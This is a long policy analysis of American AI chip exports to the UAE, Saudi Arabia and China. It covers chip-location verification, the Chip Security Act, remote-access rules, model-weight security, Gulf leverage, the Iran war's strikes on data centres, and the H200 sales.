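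The method depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts it, a decoy computer in Abu Dhabi can answer while the real chip works in China. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, so that the landmark gets no reply. But a missing reply might also mean a broken cable or a chip in storage, so somebody has to check in person.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends combining signal timing with physical inspections, because only these two of the methods it compared were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. But CSET warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention, and it expects the checks mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be,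 even after several resales, and an independent party to run the landmarks used for signal timing.

The checks would be easier to run in the Gulf than in most markets, because a few owners are putting most of the chips in a few known buildings. But a chip whose quick response indicates that it is in Abu Dhabi may still be used by a customer in Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection using the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

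### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks of this kind compulsory. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require exported advanced chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been diverted. The term covers on-site audits as well as signal timing. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. Under that option, Microsoft could vouch for its own data centre in the UAE, but G42 could not, because it is not an American company.

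Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for each one. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also considers the deadlines too long. Both criticisms are fair, though the department could order surprise visits and act before the deadlines.

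The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company had already announced its own location technology, which could meet some of the requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

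Nvidia has also campaigned against "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name, says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes only stops anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. It does not stop a company from building one. That difference could matter to a Gulf government worried about depending on Washington.

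On 8 December 2026 congressional negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will still need time to write the rules.

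### Renting chips from China

A Chinese company that rents chips gets most of the benefit of owning them. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access a feature of the previous policy, not a loophole.

That view had a legal basis. Export law covers things that cross a border or change hands, such as a chip, software or a technical drawing. When a customer in Beijing sends data to a server in Dubai and receives an answer, the chip stays where it is. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reaffirmed in 2014 that renting computing power this way is not an export.

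The Remote Access Security Act would change this by giving BIS authority over remote access itself. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but there were no reports by early December that the Senate had passed it. News reports do not list it among the three chip measures in the defence bill. A narrower proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

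BIS's November rule covers rented chips by controlling shipments to the data centres that rent them out. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But because the rule controls exports, it does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

About 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report that Rogelberg cites. The report attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a 19.9 per cent stake. The central estimate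 is almost twice what G42 may buy under its November 2025 licence.

So a critic of Gulf data centres has to explain why a Chinese customer in Abu Dhabi is worse than the same customer in Virginia. One answer is that the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, believes Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries for this reason. The American government can also order a company in Virginia to close an account, whereas in Abu Dhabi it may need help from G42 or the Emirati authorities.

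### What customer checks can catch

Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A careful operator would ask for company records, trace the owners, and refuse customers who would not say whether they were reselling the computing power. These checks can establish which company signed the contract and who owns it on paper, but they are much less reliable at showing who is using the chips. For example, a Chinese laboratory could rent through a Singaporean reseller whose owners, address and bank account were all genuine.

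The operator can look for other signs without reading customers' data. A training run usually uses thousands of chips at full power for weeks, whereas use of a chatbot rises and falls with the working day. If a small marketing company rents 5,000 chips and runs them at full power for two months, the operator has good reason to ask why. This method would probably miss a Chinese company that used a few hundred chips to run a finished model.

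The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP also leaves room for some Chinese use, since it equals about 220 Blackwell chips, or three full racks. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share resources as a single system. A Chinese company that rented three racks from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay within the rule, although it would struggle to train one large model on machines so far apart.

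### Did the July rule remove the limits on China?

Just Security argued that the limits on Chinese remote access lapsed along with the licences that imposed them. It also found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments or concessions over China in return.

Some controls stayed in place, including the list of approved end users and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But these measures did not clearly stop G42 from renting chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work, because BIS did not treat renting as an export and a cloud customer was not normally an end user of the hardware.

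The critics were therefore largely right about the period from 10 July to 19 November 2026. This is open to some argument, because BIS made claims in its November rule about the legal status of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims significant but contestable. There are no public reports of a Chinese company using G42's new chips during those four months. It is also unclear whether the chips G42 received before July were still bound by the conditions of the licence they were shipped under.

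The strongest form of the criticism has been out of date since 19 November, because the new control also covers listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide licence applications case by case. Because the new limit has a threshold and exempts recommender systems, it may still be looser than the conditions it replaced, but BIS has never published those conditions. However, BIS can now punish a country that tolerates evasion, for example by downgrading its status. The UAE fought hard for its place in Group A:5 and would have a lot to lose.

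### Protecting the model weights

Model weights are much easier to carry off than a rack of chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a finger. A thief could send it abroad in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

One defence is to restrict how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. That connection could still, in principle, carry answers to thousands of users at once, because text takes up little space. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025. Such limits do not prevent someone from carrying the drive out of the building.

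Encryption is meant to let an Emirati technician maintain the servers without being able to copy the model. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key elsewhere. The developer's server sends the key only after the chip provides signed evidence that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where the data centre's staff should not be able to read them. OpenAI's promise of "hardware-backed security" abroad refers partly to this sort of protection.

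This protection works less well against someone with time, tools and free access to the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's protections as well. The manufacturers generally do not promise to resist such physical attacks. In an Abu Dhabi data centre, an attacker could get physical access to the machines if the host state were the thief, or if it failed to stop a Chinese agent on the staff.

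In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five levels of security against them. It judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand a determined effort by the most capable states, and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. An American developer faces the same problem in Texas, but there it can call on the FBI and American courts, while in Abu Dhabi it depends partly on the security services of a government with its own interest in the technology. Brad Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre where it would control access. This would keep ordinary staff out but offer little protection against the host state.

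Developers can avoid the risk by keeping their strongest models at home, which OpenAI's security note allows. Users in the Gulf might hardly notice the delay, since a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt and back, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to finish an answer. Local rules on where data may go are a stronger reason than speed to keep a model in the country. A developer could comply by putting an older or smaller model in Abu Dhabi for government records and other sensitive work, and serving everyone else from abroad.

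## Who gains leverage when large AI data centres are built in the Gulf?

American supporters of the Gulf deals expect them to make the buyers dependent on the United States, because a country that runs its ministries and banks on Nvidia chips will want Washington's goodwill whenever it needs new ones. Critics think the dependence will run the other way, because American companies could end up with tens of billions of dollars of equipment on land, and on a power grid, that a foreign government controls. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, accepts both accounts and calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence". Which side has more leverage depends on what each could withhold and on how much of the world's computing power ends up in the Gulf.

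### What each side could withhold

The United States' main leverage is its ability to withhold future chip shipments. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but their share of the world's computing capacity would shrink quickly. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world total grows at the same rate, a campus that received no new chips for two years would have about a sixth of its original share. That would badly hurt a country that wants to be a global AI hub, but it would matter little to a ministry that only wanted to keep an existing system running.

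An American company that operates the machines itself can act faster, by closing accounts or switching off a service. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a CSET study, compared four Gulf deals and found that they differ widely in who operates the machines. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings, and Amazon is due to run the cloud in a joint project with Humain worth more than $5 billion. In Humain's separate deal with Nvidia, the Saudi company is expected to own and operate everything, which leaves Washington with the least influence over daily use.

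Chavez also describes a slower loss of control, which he calls drift. An operator starts with a licensed data centre, adds a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building. Each step complies with the rules, but no American official has assessed the resulting site as a whole. Washington could revoke a licence then, but that would be expensive and the damage would already have happened.

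The host government has power over what is already on its territory. The Emirati government can delay a permit, raise the price of electricity or, in the extreme case, seize a building. Chavez warns that without clear legal arrangements, a host's sovereignty over the site may override American influence. Seizure would lose the UAE future chips and foreign customers, and the hardware it gained would age fast. Quieter pressure would do the UAE less harm. A company with one data centre in Abu Dhabi and a permit pending for the next has a reason not to complain about how a ministry uses its model.

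Gulf investment could have a similar effect. Chavez thinks it may "invert leverage" by drawing American AI companies towards Emirati and Saudi priorities, including on human rights. Abu Dhabi's MGX already holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year and calls it "significant, but not critical". The industry's capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, of which $50 billion would be 5 per cent. Gulf investors probably have more influence over young companies that need outside money than over Microsoft or Google, which can pay for much of their building from profits.

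### How the UAE's chips would be divided

The preliminary agreement of May 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating in the country. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, the full allowance would fill roughly 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year, so equipping the 5-gigawatt campus would take a little over three years. With the chips split this way, G42 would run about 1 gigawatt of the campus and American companies about 4.

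The first licences favoured the American side even more. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they covered only data centres run by American companies and gave G42 nothing. G42 got its own licence in November 2025, for up to 35,000 chips, about a third of its yearly allowance.

Under this division, American companies will control most of the chips, which supporters can cite as evidence that Americans will control most of the capacity. But G42 funds the Abu Dhabi campus and is expected to own the buildings, so the American companies would be tenants of the Emirati state. The division could also change, because it came from an agreement between governments, and nothing in the export rule of July 2026 would stop G42 from buying more than its fifth.

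### The Gulf's share of American-designed computing power

The best available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The total includes Huawei's chips, and if they account for 2 gigawatts, which is a somewhat generous assumption, American-designed chips account for about 28.

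The market will be much larger when the Gulf sites open. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites a RAND forecast that AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. The table assumes that American designs keep the same share of the total, that the Gulf sites use only American-designed chips, and that the announced gigawatts cover the whole facility, including cooling. Because 327 gigawatts is RAND's upper figure, the table also includes a slower case in which the world reaches only a third of it.

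| Comparison | American-designed capacity worldwide | Share of 1 GW in the Gulf | Share of 5 GW in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by the end of 2025, plus the Gulf site | 29 or 33 GW | 3.4% | 15% |
| 2027, RAND forecast | 63 GW | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 2030, slower growth | 102 GW | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 2030, RAND's upper figure | 305 GW | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The 15 per cent figure is the most likely to mislead, because it compares a campus that might open around 2030 with the chips that existed in 2025. More realistic comparisons give shares of about 1.6 per cent for 1 gigawatt in 2027 and between 1.6 and 4.9 per cent for 5 gigawatts in 2030. These shares would be somewhat higher if many of the chips Epoch counted are unused, or if the announced gigawatts cover only the computing equipment.

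Saudi and Qatari projects would add to this. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the three countries' combined target at 8 to 10 gigawatts. Ten gigawatts would be 3 to 10 per cent of American-designed capacity in 2030. This is consistent with the view of Epoch's analyst, who doubted that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. The United States, by contrast, had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

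On these figures, the United States as a whole would not depend on the Gulf, and CSIS goes too far in calling the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to AI's expansion. OpenAI could still be exposed. It has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 of custom chips. If it used all of Stargate UAE, the cluster would equal about 5 per cent of that total, and losing it would matter most to nearby customers.

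Concentrating computing power at one site also gives the host leverage, because training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. On the same measure, the Abu Dhabi campus would reach about 3.6 gigawatts if cooling and other overheads took the usual share. A single site of that size would give its host unusual power over whoever trained models there. The plan to spread the later phases across the country would reduce that power, unless fast connections let the sites work as one.

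### What the Iran war showed

In 2026, Iran turned out to have a good deal of influence over the data centres, although it supplies neither chips nor land. Both theories of leverage account only for the two governments that do.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March disrupted banking, payments and consumer services across the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. The sites were ordinary cloud data centres, not the new AI clusters. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Just Security reported that month that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Amazon's status page still showed disruption in September.

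In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cites two people who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked. Emirati officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

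Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region and called them legitimate military infrastructure. According to CSIS, the Amazon systems hosting Gulf banks and public services were also processing targeting data for American military operations, and Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments before the strikes on Iran began. If so, the Gulf states faced a military risk because of Amazon's other customers. Advisers in Gulf capitals are asking whether siding with the United States protected their countries or made them targets.

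The war strengthened American leverage because Gulf states under missile attack need interceptors as well as chips from the United States. But it also gave them a reason to seek other partners. CSIS expects them to want more independence in foreign policy, though it doubts that this will lead them to spend their technology money elsewhere.

### Building time and cost

Before the war, the Gulf's main selling point was speed. A model by two of the Just Security analysts found that the UAE took an average of about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with about two years in the United States. The analysts then added what they considered fairly conservative costs of war:

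- a six-month delay in construction;
- a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, because of disrupted shipping;
- war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the capital spending each year.

With those changes, the expected return on a data centre in the UAE fell below the return on one in the United States. The delay probably lowers the return more than the insurance does. At Stargate UAE's reported cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, insuring a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $15 million a year. If the same building held 35,000 chips, each rented at an assumed $4 an hour, a six-month delay would postpone about $610 million of income.

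The Abu Dhabi campus has not obviously been delayed that long. Khazna finished the first two buildings about 19 months after the presidents unveiled the project, though they have not yet been commissioned. The Just Security analysts also concluded from satellite images that construction had continued through the fighting. But the project is state-backed and has air defences, so it may not show what private builders would face.

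Cheap energy, the other usual argument for building in the Gulf, is disputed. CSIS describes the region's energy as abundant and cheap, but Amelia Michael of GovAI, a research organisation, finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Epoch AI suggests that companies plan data centres there partly to get close to wealthy investors. That would explain why projects continue when the costs look unfavourable, and it would mean that the host gets more leverage from its capital than from its electricity.

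Forecasts differ on how the war will affect investment. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects a lasting slowdown, with some money moving to places that are easier to defend and insure. The Middle East Institute argues that the fundamentals of the Gulf's case, including its capital, haven't changed. Combs (2026) reports in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* that Nvidia said in October it remained committed to the region. The asset manager Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

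### Opposition at home

Public opposition to data centres at home gives American companies a reason of their own to look abroad. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in the four months to the summer of 2026. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, and opposition was strongest among people under 30.

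Grid equipment is also scarce. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Imports met 71 per cent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted the use of foreign components in the grid, which could lengthen the wait for equipment.

Trump responded in August by telling Americans to embrace data centres or end up "backwards and poor", according to The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026). The article appeared before midterm elections in which data centres had become a defining issue for many. In November he threatened to tax companies that build data centres in other countries. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes this threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

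The tax threat gives Washington leverage that doesn't depend on export licences. But the tax would fall on the American tenants of Gulf data centres, and the threat undercuts the administration's own policy of spreading American technology. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty in Washington and turmoil at Nvidia could give regional technology firms an edge. If an American cloud company stayed at home, G42 could fill the gap in Abu Dhabi.

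The more that local opposition in the United States drives companies to build data centres in the Gulf, the weaker the claim that building there serves democracy. Residents of Georgia or Virginia can fill a council meeting and vote out officials who approve a data centre, while residents of Abu Dhabi cannot. CSIS lists the Gulf's "more accommodating regulatory environment" among its attractions, and some of the speed that companies value there comes from the public's lack of a say. Grid shortages and slow permits in the United States have causes besides local opposition, however, so a company that builds in the Gulf isn't necessarily trying to avoid voters.

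### What Washington received

The largest single pledge is the UAE's, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would be $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. CSIS puts the commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to US-linked technology at about $2.5 trillion. The sovereign wealth funds of those three countries and Kuwait together hold a little over $5 trillion, so meeting the commitments from the funds would take about half of their assets. Some of the money is real, including Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, but the totals are better read as statements of intent.

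Under the chip agreement, each side was supposed to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar, and later rounds of licences were to depend on how the Emirati investments progressed. That gave Washington a way to enforce the pledge as long as it controlled each shipment. With the July 2026 rule, Washington gave up most of its control over shipments to G42 until at least April 2027.

The UAE also supported the American campaign against Iran, at considerable cost. Goldman Sachs projected that a prolonged war could shrink the UAE's economy by about 5 per cent. A loyal partner near the Strait of Hormuz was useful to an administration at war, and the Just Security analysts think the July rule was partly a reward for that support.

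Just Security found no new commitment on China in July 2026 beyond the UAE's earlier promise to cut its AI ties there. A defender could reply that the UAE had already done its part through its investments and its break with Huawei, and that the rule was Washington's side of an existing bargain. That is a fair answer to the claim that the United States got nothing, but it doesn't explain why Washington gave up its means of holding the UAE to promises that would take ten years to fulfil.

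### The World Liberty Financial stake

The deals also coincided with payments to the president's family. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency firm founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities received $187 million from the first instalment. Later in 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's token, which is meant to stay worth one dollar. World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves behind such tokens.

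Critics call this a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, so the Trump administration was deciding whether to supply chips to a man who had just paid the president's family. The White House replied that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and there are no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons were handling it. World Liberty denied that the deal had anything to do with chips.

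A conflict of interest exists when someone with power over a decision stands to gain privately from one of the parties to it, even if no bribe is proven. The White House's answer is weak on this point because a trust run by a president's children does not separate him from the family's gains. The separate charge that the stake bought the chips requires evidence that officials changed a decision because of the money.

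The timing doesn't provide that evidence. The Emirati investment came before the May 2025 agreement, the November licence and the July 2026 rule, but the Biden administration had already approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September 2024. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for its own licence, and Humain received one for the same number of chips on the same day. Humain is an imperfect comparison, though, because members of Trump's family also have business ties to Saudi Arabia.

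The July rule fits the suspicion better, because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, but it could also have been a reward for support in the war. Just Security says only that the family's financial ties "may also have helped". Internal messages, testimony from licensing officials or a record of who overruled objections could settle the matter, but none has become public.

### A strategic bargain

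Supporters in the region describe the relationship as strategic. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) presents the Gulf states as partners in AI's physical infrastructure, whose importance to Washington no longer rests only on oil, shipping lanes and military bases. The United States bought Saudi oil and protected the kingdom for decades without needing to call the arrangement democratic.

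Chavez makes the most careful case that the deals could project democratic values. He concedes that the partners are not democracies, but thinks the deals could still do this if the parties build transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. The licence terms he expected included logging, audits, American inspection rights and a ban on Chinese technology and personnel. Those terms would let Washington track its chips and help keep China away from them, but they would not give residents of Abu Dhabi any right to know what a ministry does with their data, or any way to object.

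The bargain is therefore an ordinary strategic one. It could help democracies as a group if the UAE's money and its distance from China strengthen the American side, but an alliance with any useful monarchy could do the same. Such a bargain can be judged by whether Washington got good terms. It got real support in a war and some investment. In July 2026 it gave up much of its control over the UAE's chip supply in return for promises it can no longer easily enforce.

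## Does the argument justify selling AI chips to China itself?

The bargain with the UAE depends on the UAE being a partner, whereas China is the rival that the Gulf sales are supposed to hold back. Yet the Trump administration has allowed some sales of AI chips to Chinese companies since 2025. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Techkoll reports that he applied this to China at the hearing, saying it should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure.

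### The premises with a different buyer

Little of the case for a "democratic alternative" survives the change of customer.

| Premise | Gulf buyers | China |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will get AI from someone | Clearer for models than for chips | True, since China makes its own models and chips |
| The other supplier will be China | Weak for advanced chips until about 2030 | True by definition, but Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand |
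| The American product has better safeguards | Some evidence for models, little for chips | Irrelevant, because Chinese developers run their own models |
| The remaining risks can be contained | Depends on audits and customer checks | Much harder, because the buyer is the party the checks are meant to exclude |

Of the four meanings of "democratic" that exporters use, only American origin applies to chips sold to China. Selling to China does not strengthen an alliance against China, and an Nvidia chip does not protect Chinese users from censorship or the police. A supporter could cite Jason Kwon's bet that engagement makes governments freer, but Clinton made the same bet on China in 2000, and the political freedom he hoped for did not follow.

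Supporters of the sales mostly appeal to American interests rather than democracy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia says that Chinese revenue pays for American research and that every chip it sells there takes a sale from Huawei. None of these claims depends on the sales having anything to do with democracy.

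### From the 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. The administration restricted the H800 too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but fast memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

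The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and the next month Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that a payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous sale safer.

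On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. In January he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States, which they must do for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids calling it an export tax.

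### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the H200 decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case, so approval is possible but not guaranteed.

The new policy covers chips that were already on sale in the United States, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The Blackwell chips bound for the Gulf are far too powerful to qualify.

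Some conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity needed for them. For any product, the total performance of the units sent to China also cannot exceed half that of the units the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. This limit is looser than it looks because it counts old American sales, even if American customers have moved on to better chips, and because it applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own allowance.

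Other conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no forbidden party will use them remotely;
- describe how the buyer will guard the chips and check its own customers;
- name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- verify that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
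- have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment.

A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but not how a Chinese company uses it. American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a site in China, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. A promise from a private buyer in Shanghai is therefore less reliable than the same promise from a company that American inspectors can visit.

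The rule also produces some odd results. BIS still presumes it will deny chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, although the same company could get a case-by-case review for one in Shanghai. The export regulations define "military end user" to include the national police, so on paper a Chinese police force faces a stricter test for H200s than an Emirati one faces for the much faster Blackwells.

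### How many H200s China bought

Six months after the rule took effect, almost none of the chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His description covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

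By then Beijing was the main obstacle. That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

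The American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s. But James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing requires most of these chips to stay outside the mainland. That leaves Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 100,000 H200s would need about 125 megawatts before cooling.

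The 20,000 chips delivered by August have about the same computing power as 5,900 Blackwells, a sixth of what G42 alone may buy under its November 2025 licence. ByteDance is thought to be renting roughly ten times as much computing power from American cloud companies as those 20,000 chips provide. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

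### Would sales keep China dependent?

The dependence argument has a sound basis in software. Chinese engineers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to Huawei's Ascend chips is slow and expensive. DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Ascends shows how much the difference between the two systems can matter. A company that can buy Nvidia's H200s has less reason to switch, and Huawei then gets less help from customers in fixing its software.

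But China was already trying to replace American chips when it could buy them freely. Beijing set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the American controls. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. David Sacks, who had argued for selling to China, conceded the next month that Beijing was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

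The July decision to allow some purchases is consistent with this. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while continuing to pursue self-sufficiency. If they are right, China is using H200s to get through the years before Huawei can supply it. Chinese AI companies would train better models in the meantime, and the United States would gain little lasting influence.

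A supporter can reply that Beijing limits purchases because it knows its companies would otherwise choose Nvidia. That is probably true, and it shows that Beijing sees dependence as a real danger. But Beijing can block a policy of creating dependence by stopping the chips at customs. American officials also make dependence harder to create when they describe addiction as the aim, or cut off a chip they allowed the year before. To use its leverage, Washington would have to stop the sales again, and every interruption gives Chinese companies another reason to stop relying on American chips.

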